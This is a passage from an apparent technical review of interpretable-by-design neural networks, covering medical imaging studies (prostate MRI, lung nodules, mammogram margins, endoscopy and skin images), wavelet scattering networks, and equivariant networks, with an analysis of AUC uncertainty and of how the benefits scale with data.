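Sobecki (2021), in *Effect of domain knowledge encoding in CNN model architecture*, compared two networks built from the same parts. In both, a separate subnetwork processes each series, and the network also receives the zone of the suspicious spot. The ordinary version joins the features from all the series and uses them together to classify the spot. The PI-RADS version has a separate classifier for each of T2, diffusion and contrast. It averages the diffusion and contrast outputs in the peripheral zone, and the T2 and diffusion outputs in the transition zone.

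Suppose the subnetworks output 1.2 for diffusion, −0.4 for contrast and −2.0 for T2, where a positive number indicates cancer. In the peripheral zone, the network averages diffusion and contrast to get 0.4, so it predicts cancer. In the transition zone, it averages diffusion and T2 to get −0.4, so it predicts no cancer. A doctor could see which series were used and what each contributed, but not how a subnetwork computes its output from the images. The average is also cruder than the PI-RADS rule, which makes one series dominant, because the network weights both equally. Sobecki wanted to make learning more stable and did not measure interpretability.

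The training data contained 330 suspicious findings from 204 patients, and only 76 of the findings were clinically significant cancers. Sobecki trained each network on four fifths of the findings and validated it on the rest, rotating the fifths and repeating the whole procedure, which gave ten versions of each design. The measure was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless finding, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the average AUCs when training stopped early:

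| Passes through the training data | Ordinary network | PI-RADS network |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 75 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. With longer training, both networks levelled off at about 0.85, the PI-RADS network after 50 to 75 passes and the ordinary one after about 200. On a separate test set of 208 findings from 140 patients, the PI-RADS network scored 0.84 and the ordinary one 0.82. Sobecki couldn't test whether this difference was significant, because the website that scored the predictions accepted only two submissions a day.

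The faster learning is the most reliable result. The ordinary network was also given each finding's zone, so it could have learned a similar rule, and its eventual AUC suggests that it learned something just as useful. The built-in rule seems to have made good solutions easier to find without improving the best ones. This is evidence against a large loss of accuracy from this constraint, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

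It also only weakly supports the idea that domain knowledge improves accuracy when data are scarce, since few data sets in this field are much smaller. One reason may be that the rule changes only how the network combines its subnetworks. The subnetworks, which contain most of the parameters, can overfit as easily as before. Sobecki reports that both networks did overfit, and suggests this may have hidden a benefit.

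### How precise an AUC is

A standard formula gives the approximate standard error (SE) of an AUC. If A is the AUC, m the number of cases with the disease and n the number without it,

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (mn),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). If significant cancers were as common in Sobecki's test set as in the training set, it contained about 48 of them and 160 other findings. With A = 0.84, the standard error is 0.037, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because findings from the same patient are not independent.

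Comparing two networks on the same cases is more precise than this suggests, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If the errors in the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.037 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 0.024. The interval for Sobecki's difference of 0.02 then runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.07, so the PI-RADS rule could have either lowered or raised the AUC.

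"No significant difference" means only that the interval includes zero, which is likely in any small study unless the true difference is large. On the same assumptions, a study would need about 2,300 findings to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02. To show that an interpretable network is about as accurate as an ordinary one, researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, then check that the interval rules out a larger one. Sobecki's comparison would not pass this test with a limit of 0.02.

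Claims that a new network is *better* have the same weakness. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from a leading medical imaging conference. In the papers on classification, the median gain in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images. Demonstrating a gain that small would take at least eight times as many images. For 86% of these papers, the researchers estimated a more than 5% chance that the winning method was not really better than the runner-up, and for 58% the chance was above 30%. Only 13% of the papers included a significance test. The estimates depend on how often two networks are right about the same images, which papers rarely report, but the conclusion held across a range of plausible values.

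### Predicting the features of a lung nodule

Radiologists judge whether a lung nodule, a small growth, is likely to be cancer partly from its appearance. *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network for Lung Nodule Malignancy* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that reports visual features of the nodule along with its prediction of whether the nodule is cancerous. Shared convolutional layers process a CT scan of the nodule and feed five branches. Each branch predicts one yes-no feature: whether the nodule is free of calcium deposits, solid, round, sharply outlined or easy to see.

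The final layers receive the shared convolutional features and the inner layers of the branches, but not the five answers themselves. The network is therefore not a concept bottleneck, and its prediction can depend on information that has no name. Shen and colleagues' examples include a nodule for which the network got four features wrong but the diagnosis right, and another for which it got every feature right but the diagnosis wrong. The features describe the nodule, but a doctor can't tell from them how the network reached its answer.

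The baseline was the same network without the branches, trained and tested on the same parts of the data. Its average AUC was 0.847, compared with 0.856 for the network with branches. The network with branches scored higher in all four test rounds, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.005 to 0.013. This interval is probably too narrow, because it is based on only four differences, and the networks' training data overlapped between rounds.

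Even if the gain is real, it may come mostly from the extra labels, as in Koh and colleagues' knee study, because the baseline was not trained on the five features. The target is also a problem because the data set contains no confirmed diagnoses, so "malignant" means that radiologists found the nodule suspicious. The same group of radiologists rated the features, so a network that learns them may partly be learning how those radiologists judge.

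The network also predicts some named features much more accurately than others. The AUC was 0.930 for calcium deposits but only 0.568 for roundness, which is close to guessing. Shen and colleagues left out two of the more informative signs, spikes and lobes at the nodule's edge, because the data set contained errors in those labels.

### Judging a breast mass by its margin

A stricter design comes from a group that includes Rudin. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms, on which radiologists describe the edge, or margin, of a mass. A circumscribed margin is clearly defined, an indistinct one is blurred, and a spiculated one has spikes and often indicates cancer. The network compares the mass with 11 stored examples of these margins and gives each type a score. It then calculates a malignancy score from these three numbers alone:

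−16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated.

Another formula turns this score into a probability. Nothing else in the image can affect the result, so this network has far more decision-level interpretability than the lung nodule network.

The original ProtoPNet was accurate on validation images but relied on tissue outside the mass. The researchers therefore had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and added a penalty for matches anywhere else. The new network also averages the best 5% of matches for each stored example instead of taking only the best one.

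The baseline was VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet like IAIA-BL. The test set had 78 images for margins and 75 for malignancy, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the AUC:

| Task | IAIA-BL | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of margin | 0.951 (0.905 to 0.996) | 0.947 (0.898 to 0.996) |
| Malignancy | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.94) | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.93) |

For margins, IAIA-BL and VGG-16 were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the original ProtoPNet, which scored 0.911. VGG-16 benefited because the researchers stopped its training when it did best on the test images, while IAIA-BL benefited from learning from the radiologist's markings.

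For malignancy, the interpretable network scored 0.03 lower than VGG-16, as one would expect if the margin alone doesn't contain all the relevant information. Barnett and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 may have used other clues, such as the density of the surrounding tissue, which is related to the patient's age. Radiologists, who had more information than either network, reached 0.91. With 75 images, the true gap could be much larger than 0.03 or zero, so the paper's claim of "equal or higher performance" is better supported for margins than for malignancy.

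The constraint did make the network rely more on the relevant part of the image. Barnett and colleagues measured what share of the area that most influenced each network lay inside the mass. It was 94% for IAIA-BL, 51% for the original ProtoPNet and about half for VGG-16, although the VGG-16 figure relies on post-hoc heatmaps.

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, later tested the same network on images from elsewhere, after retraining VGG-16 to correct a bug in the first study. On 103 images from Emory University, the AUC for margins fell from 0.95 to 0.63 for IAIA-BL and from 0.95 to 0.68 for VGG-16. For malignancy, it fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for IAIA-BL and from 0.88 to 0.80 for VGG-16. (One passage in the paper gives IAIA-BL's Emory result as 0.84, which conflicts with the comparison between sites.)

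The gap is clearer in the counts of individual decisions. Each network used a threshold set on the original data to miss fewer than 20% of cancers. At Emory, each network flagged 26 of the 27 images with cancer, but IAIA-BL also flagged 65 of the 76 benign images, compared with 43 for VGG-16. The images come from only 58 patients, and other thresholds could change the result, but these counts suggest that a network loses accuracy when it judges malignancy by margins alone.

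Moffett and colleagues conclude that interpretability can carry over to new hospitals even when accuracy doesn't, because IAIA-BL still highlighted the mass. This is true of location, although Emory's radiologists drew looser boxes around each mass, which made a high score easier. It is less true of the explanation as a whole, which consists of margin scores. For indistinct margins at Emory, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Some of that may reflect disagreement between radiologists, since one person had labelled all the original images and several had labelled Emory's. A doctor at Emory could still have seen a correctly placed highlight with the wrong description of the margin.

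### Adding up colour and texture

Doctors looking for disease in the gut or on the skin pay attention to colour and texture. *E pluribus unum interpretable convolutional neural networks* (Dimas, Cholopoulou and Iakovidis, 2023) introduces EPU-CNN, which separates these properties before any learning takes place. Fixed formulas turn a photograph into four images. One shows how green or red each point is, another how blue or yellow, a third the broad pattern of light and dark, and the last the fine detail. Each image goes to its own CNN, which produces a score Cᵢ between −1 and 1. The probability of disease is

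σ(β + C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄),

where β is a learned constant and σ is the same S-shaped function as in tiSFM.

Suppose β is 0 and the scores are 0.9 for green–red, 0.4 for blue–yellow, −0.1 for light–dark and 0.2 for fine detail. The sum is 1.4, which gives a probability of 80%, and a doctor can see that redness contributed most. As in ExplaiNN, the parts can't exchange information, so EPU-CNN can't learn that a red patch matters only where the texture is rough, unless one of the four images shows both. Each of the four CNNs is also as hard to interpret as an ordinary CNN.

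Dimas and colleagues built EPU versions of five ordinary CNNs and compared them on three collections of endoscopy images and three tasks with skin lesions. The table shows the AUC of the ordinary network and then of the EPU version for three of the five:

| Task | Small custom CNN | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy, KID | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| Endoscopy, Endovis | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.93 → 0.89 | 0.88 → 0.84 |
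| Endoscopy, Kvasir | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.85 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.79 |
| Carcinoma or mole | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.87 → 0.97 | 0.69 → 0.88 |
| Carcinoma or melanoma | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.78 |
| Melanoma or mole | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.86 |

Across the five networks and six tasks, the EPU version had a higher AUC than the ordinary network 14 times and a lower one 14 times, with two ties. The three largest gains were all in distinguishing carcinomas from moles, where some of the ordinary networks did unusually badly. All the networks started from random weights, which puts large ones such as ResNet-50 at a disadvantage on small medical datasets. Pretraining might have improved the ordinary networks more than the EPU versions, whose inputs no longer look like ordinary photographs. The EPU versions also contain four CNNs instead of one.

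The choice of properties affected accuracy more predictably. On endoscopy images, the two colour channels alone gave an AUC of 0.96, and adding the other two properties lowered it to 0.92. This fits the clinical view that colour is the main sign of disease in the gut. Using fewer properties made the explanation simpler and the classification more accurate, but the researchers found this by testing all 15 combinations, so the result may be partly due to chance.

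To measure interpretability, Dimas and colleagues used photographs of apples and bananas and checked how often each score pointed to the correct fruit. The best version did so about 73% of the time. This check is another measure of accuracy, because a colour score that points to "apple" for a red banana counts as a mistake even though it reflects the colour correctly. Nobody tested whether doctors could use the four scores to catch errors.

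A network can have an interpretable last step without any built-in clinical knowledge. In Sengupta and Anastasio's *A Test Statistic Estimation-based Approach for Establishing Self-interpretable CNN-based Binary Classifiers* (2024), a second network learns to turn a scan into a map whose pixel values add up to a trained classifier's score. The two networks had similar accuracy on three tasks, as expected, since the second learns to copy the first. The map shows exactly how much each location adds to the score, but the layers that produce the map remain opaque.

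### How few networks anyone has tested

Networks like these are rare in medical imaging. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024 that used explainable AI on radiological images of cancer. Only 21 (5.7%) relied on models that were interpretable by design. Another 305 explained a finished model, and 45 combined the two approaches.

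The 21 can include simple models such as short decision trees, so the number of interpretable CNNs must be even smaller. Only seven of the 371 studies mainly used newer designs such as prototypes, concept bottlenecks or causal models. Moffett and colleagues cite an earlier review of 90 mammogram models in which only IAIA-BL was interpretable by design.

Combining the results of many small studies could narrow the uncertainty, but too few are comparable. The networks described here differ in organ, type of image, baseline and what they make readable. Other studies in the field add little, because only 65 of the 371 shared their code and 178 reported no check of their explanations. Of the 193 that reported one, 10 used only quantitative measures. Most used the opinions of experts or other users, which can show whether an explanation looks plausible but not whether it is faithful to the model.

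## Fixed wavelet filters on photographs, and the effect of more data

DNA researchers can copy known motifs into a network's first layer, and radiologists can list the signs of disease, but nobody has a comparable list of the patterns that separate a thousand classes of everyday photographs. Prior knowledge about photographs is mostly geometric. For example, people know that a photograph still shows a dog if the dog moves a few pixels to the left or its outline stretches a little as it turns. The scattering transform, which the mathematician Stéphane Mallat developed, builds this knowledge into a convolutional network with no learned filters.

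### Wavelets, modulus and averaging

*Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) describes a network in which every filter is a wavelet, a short burst of waves that fades out on all sides. Each wavelet responds to stripes or edges of one width and direction, which you can read from its formula. The filters are copies of the same wavelet at several sizes and angles.

A wavelet's response depends on exactly where the stripes fall, and changes sign if light and dark stripes swap places. The transform therefore uses pairs of wavelets whose waves are a quarter of a cycle apart, and combines their responses a and b into the modulus, √(a² + b²). The modulus keeps the strength of the stripes but discards their phase, which is their position within one cycle. For example, if the responses are 3 and 4, the modulus is 5. A slight shift in the stripes might change the responses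 to 4.8 and 1.4, but the modulus would still be 5.

The network then averages the modulus over a window of the image, so shifts much smaller than the window hardly matter. The output of the first layer is

S₁(u, λ₁) = |x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ φ (u),

where x is the photograph, ⋆ means sliding a filter over an image, ψ_λ₁ is the wavelet with size and direction λ₁, the bars are the modulus, φ is the averaging window and u is a position.

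Averaging also discards how the stripes vary within the window. A second layer recovers some of this by applying wavelets to the modulus before averaging it:

S₂(u, λ₁, λ₂) = | |x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ ψ_λ₂ | ⋆ φ (u).

If patches of fine stripes alternate with plain areas, for example, S₂ measures how far apart the patches are. Bruna and Mallat show two textures that have nearly the same first-layer outputs but clearly different second-layer ones. Few layers are needed, since with Bruna and Mallat's widest window the first layer held 73% of the energy (the sum of the squared values) of a set of photographs, the second 22% and the third less than 4%.

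### Why the result is stable

The Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each frequency occurs in the whole image, can also be insensitive to shifts, but it is sensitive to deformation. Stretching a photograph by 1% turns a pattern with 100 stripes across the frame into one with 99. The Fourier transform measures those two frequencies separately, so the stretch moves fine detail from one measurement to another. A wavelet tuned to 100 stripes responds to a broad band around that number, and the bands get wider as the frequency rises, much as the mel bands do for sound. A 1% stretch therefore has little effect on the wavelet measurements at any frequency.

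Mallat proved a limit on the change. Let τ be the distance that a deformation moves each point, and ∇τ the rate at which this distance varies across the image. For a network with m layers and a window 2^J pixels wide, the change in the output is at most

C × m × ‖x‖ × ( max|τ| / 2^J + max|∇τ| ),

where C is a constant and ‖x‖ the overall size of the pixel values. (The formula leaves out a term that is negligible for smooth deformations.) If the whole photograph shifts by 2 pixels and the window is 16 pixels wide, the first term in the brackets is 2/16 = 0.125 and the second is 0.

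This guarantee covers every image, including ones unlike any in a training set, but it doesn't ensure that the outputs separate the classes. Bruna and Mallat got the best results of their time on handwritten digits and textures, where much of the variation within a class comes from shifts and small deformations. Photographs of the same kind of object, such as typewriters, also differ in many other ways.

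### Learning one dictionary

Fixed wavelets alone do badly on ImageNet. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* added three learned layers that mix the scattering outputs at each position, which reduced the error to 43.0%, compared with 43.1% for AlexNet. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zarka, Thiry and colleagues objected that nobody understood mathematically what those layers did, and replaced them with a calculation whose purpose is known.

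Their network computes the scattering outputs at 14 × 14 positions and reduces those at each position to a list of 256 numbers, β. It then describes β as a sum of a few columns from a learned matrix D, called a dictionary, which has 2,048 columns. The amounts of each column, α, can't be negative, and the network chooses them to minimise

½ ‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σα.

The first term makes the description accurate, and the second keeps it short. If the columns were all at right angles and λ were 1, a column that matched β with a strength of 3 would get an amount of 2, and one with a strength of 0.8 would get 0. In the trained network, about 4% of the columns, or roughly 80, get an amount above zero at each position.

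Twelve layers carry out the minimisation step by step:

αₙ = ReLU( αₙ₋₁ + Dᵀ(β − Dαₙ₋₁) − λₙ ).

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and λₙ falls gradually to λ. All twelve layers use the same D, so together they have only one matrix to learn. Zarka and colleagues also tried replacing Dᵀ with a separate learned matrix, Wᵀ:

| Network | Top-1 accuracy, classifier with two hidden layers | Top-1 accuracy, linear classifier |
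|---|---|---|
| Scattering alone | 42.0% | 26.1% |
| Scattering and dictionary D | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| Scattering, D and a separate W | 62.8% | not reported |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | not applicable |

With one dictionary, the network was more accurate than AlexNet, though AlexNet was already an old and weak baseline. Removing the constraint on W raised accuracy by another 3.6 points, but the layers then no longer solved the minimisation problem, so keeping the calculation in a known form lowered accuracy by that amount.

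Even with D alone, the proof that the layers converge doesn't apply to the trained network. The researchers proved that the twelve steps converge quickly if the columns overlap little and the description is short enough. This requires a certain product to be below 0.5, but in the trained network it is about 60. They found by experiment that the steps converge anyway, so a mathematician can state what problem the layers solve and check that they nearly solve it. The proof also doesn't explain what any of the 2,048 columns stands for, and the classifier's hidden layers are as opaque as AlexNet's.

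### Discarding phase in every layer

Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, went deeper, with eleven layers of wavelets on ImageNet. Each layer computes

xⱼ₊₁ = |W Pⱼ xⱼ|,

where W now stands for the fixed wavelets. Pⱼ is a learned matrix that mixes the feature maps at each position without looking at neighbouring positions. Another version passes on both the modulus and the original responses, W Pⱼ xⱼ, so later layers can still use phases that carry information, such as where in the frame an object is. All the scattering networks below end in a linear classifier:

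| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering alone | 72.3% | 27.0% |
| With learned mixing | 88.3% | 64.1% |
| With learned mixing and access to phases | 92.3% | 69.9% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) or ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 91.2% | 69.8% |

A network with fixed spatial filters therefore matched an ordinary CNN, ResNet-18, on ImageNet. However, ResNet-18 is a small network, and its accuracy is well below the 76.1% of an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers also took the ResNet figures from published results rather than running those networks themselves.

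"Phase collapse" is the researchers' explanation of why this works. For example, a wavelet might respond to a texture of strong stripes with 5 or −5, depending on where the stripes fall, and to a texture of weak stripes with 2 or −2. Both classes average 0, so a linear classifier can't separate them. After the modulus removes the signs, the averages are 5 and 2.

Guth and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the modulus with a step that shrinks weak responses but keeps the phase. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 77.5% in the version with access to phases. In the other version it fell from 88.3% to 63.3%, below scattering with no learned mixing. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the rest of the design stayed the same.

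According to the theory, the matrices Pⱼ should produce mixtures whose average strength differs between classes. The theory doesn't specify which mixtures training will find, and nobody tested whether people could recognise them. The mixing also makes the wavelets less informative than in the first layer. A wavelet in the eighth layer still detects vertical stripes, but in a mixture of feature maps that may not correspond to anything people can name.

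### Eight filters for a modern network

Later work suggests that ordinary training produces similar spatial filters by itself. Much like Guth and colleagues' design, ConvNeXt uses one set of filters, 7 pixels wide, to combine neighbouring positions within a single feature map, and other layers to mix the maps. Earlier studies had grouped millions of these trained filters into eight basic shapes. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, showed that simple formulas describe the eight well. One blurs the image, one sharpens it, and the other six measure how brightness changes from left to right or from top to bottom.

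They then trained a ConvNeXt V2 Tiny on ImageNet with its spatial filters frozen at these formulas. Over three runs, its accuracy averaged 82.5%, compared with 82.8% when it could learn all its filters. The gap of 0.25 points is larger than the variation between runs, but it is small for a network with only eight kinds of spatial filter.

The network still benefited from ordinary training. Lindeberg and colleagues used a fully trained network to choose which of the eight shapes went where, and the remaining weights started from pretrained values. Those weights also had to adapt, since accuracy was only 65.7% when the researchers put the formulas into a finished network without retraining it.

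As with SincNet, the readable filters are a small part of the network. For 384 feature maps, 7-by-7 filters have 18,816 weights, while a matrix that mixes the maps has at least 147,456. Fixing the filters barely reduces accuracy, but most of the computation remains as hard to read as before.

### Convolution against transformers

None of these experiments varied the number of photographs, so they can't show whether built-in geometry remains useful as data grow. The best-known evidence comes from comparing CNNs with vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images. In 2020, researchers at Google found that vision transformers were less accurate than comparable CNNs when trained on ImageNet alone, but overtook them after pretraining on hundreds of millions of photographs. Many people concluded that convolution helps only when data are limited.

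ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN that borrows several design choices from transformers, weakened that conclusion. Lindeberg and colleagues describe its performance as competitive with that of transformers, so part of the transformers' lead may have come from other features of their design.

### Adding a symmetry to photographs

A cleaner test adds one assumption to a network and leaves the rest alone. An ordinary CNN is equivariant to shifts, meaning that if the photograph moves, the feature maps move with it. Researchers can build in other symmetries in the same way. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, made ConvNeXt equivariant to 90-degree rotations by using every spatial filter in four orientations. Rotating the photograph by 90 degrees then only rearranges the responses in a known way, so a network that detects vertical edges also detects horizontal ones.

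They trained both versions from scratch on nine collections, with between 3,300 and 262,000 images each, and repeated every run three times. They also tested a version that discards the orientation before the final layer, so that an upright photograph and a sideways one must get the same answer. These are five of the nine, in order of size:

| Collection | Ordinary | Equivariant | Orientation discarded |
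|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 56.1% | 71.4% | 63.8% |
| Aircraft | 29.1% | 57.0% | 48.6% |
| Scenes | 35.8% | 38.5% | 27.7% |
| Food | 69.4% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Tissue slides | 83.2% | 85.0% | 84.4% |

The equivariant network scored higher on all nine collections, by an average of 10.3 points. Its lead shrank by about 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in the number of images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. SincNet's advantage over free filters also shrank with more data.

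The slope is less certain than it looks because the collections differ in subject as well as size. Without the aircraft collection, the slope drops to 6.2 points. The largest collection, the tissue slides, is also a yes-or-no task on which the ordinary network already did well. Training on different-sized samples of one collection would be a better test. In a similar comparison of two vision transformers, the equivariant one led by 10.5 points on average, but the decline with collection size wasn't statistically significant.

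After pretraining on ImageNet, the order reversed. The ordinary ConvNeXt was now 2.8 points ahead on average.

### A fading benefit or a growing cost

More data reduce estimation error, so a constraint helps less, but any approximation error it adds remains. The ordinary network's lead after pretraining therefore suggests that the constraint adds approximation error.

Building in an assumption can lower accuracy if the assumption is slightly wrong. Photographs have a right way up, with the sky usually at the top. The version that discards orientation can't use this, and on scenes it scored 8 points below the ordinary network and almost 11 below the equivariant one. On food and tissue slides, where orientation is little help in identifying the class, discarding it lowered the score by less than a point compared with keeping it. On pets and aircraft, discarding it lowered the score by about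 8 points, but this version still scored well above the ordinary network, probably because both collections are small.

The equivariant network avoids most of this problem because its final layer can treat the four orientations differently. To check that it does, Hölzl and colleagues gave all four the same weights in trained networks. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points without pretraining and by 4.9 points with it.

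The equivariant network's deficit after pretraining may instead come from its size. Because it uses each filter four times, it has only a sixth of the ordinary network's parameters, 8.4 million against 50.3 million. Having fewer parameters helps with 3,000 images but may hurt with over a million. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) proves that enforcing equivariance can increase the error of a network of a given size even when the target is perfectly symmetric. In its example, an unconstrained network with a single hidden unit has a lower error than any equivariant network of that size. Enforcing the symmetry in every layer can also require a larger network. Hölzl and colleagues didn't pretrain an equivariant network with 50 million parameters, so nobody knows how much of the 2.8-point deficit would remain at that size.

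### When the symmetry is exact

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that has a symmetry built in, on the task of predicting how simulated solid objects move and collide. The built-in assumption can't be wrong here, because the laws of motion are the same wherever the scene is and whichever way it faces, provided that gravity is rotated with it.

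With a fixed amount of computation, the equivariant network had a lower error, and the gap widened with less training data. The ordinary network could close the gap through augmentation (training on randomly turned and shifted copies of each scene), but only over thousands of passes through the data. On photographs, however, Hölzl and colleagues found that adding quarter-turned copies lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 7.7 points on average. Their networks trained for at most 300 passes, and training on turned copies makes it harder for a network to use the fact that photographs are normally upright. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) found that augmentation was also not reliable enough to make a network equivariant when objects change size independently of one another.

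Brehmer and colleagues then gave both networks practically unlimited data and varied only the computation, C, measured in arithmetic operations. The lowest errors followed

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268  and  equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

At 10¹⁶ operations, the ordinary network's error is 2.3 times as large as the other's, and at 10¹⁹ it is 1.8 times as large. If the two formulas held indefinitely, the ordinary network would catch up at around 10²⁷ operations. But the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap almost completely, so the results fit a constant advantage just as well.

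This result suggests that a correct constraint can do more than make up for missing data. Data weren't scarce here, and the constraint still roughly halved the error. Computation limited the networks, and a network that doesn't have to learn the symmetry can use its training for the rest of the task. The saving in computation may be smaller in practice, because the researchers counted operations rather than hours. Two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant one used its hardware less efficiently.

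It also covers only one task, with transformers instead of CNNs, and the largest runs used about a millionth of the computation used for the largest language models of 2024. Evidence for equivariant image networks at such scales is missing. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) tests networks with at most half a million parameters and says it is unclear whether its results hold for larger ones.

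These scaling studies all measure accuracy or prediction error, not whether people understand the networks better. Hölzl and colleagues come closest by testing how features change when a photograph is rotated by 90 degrees. A simple linear rule accounted for 96% of the change in the equivariant network and 28% in the ordinary one. A person could therefore predict how the rotation changes the equivariant network's features without knowing what any of them detects.
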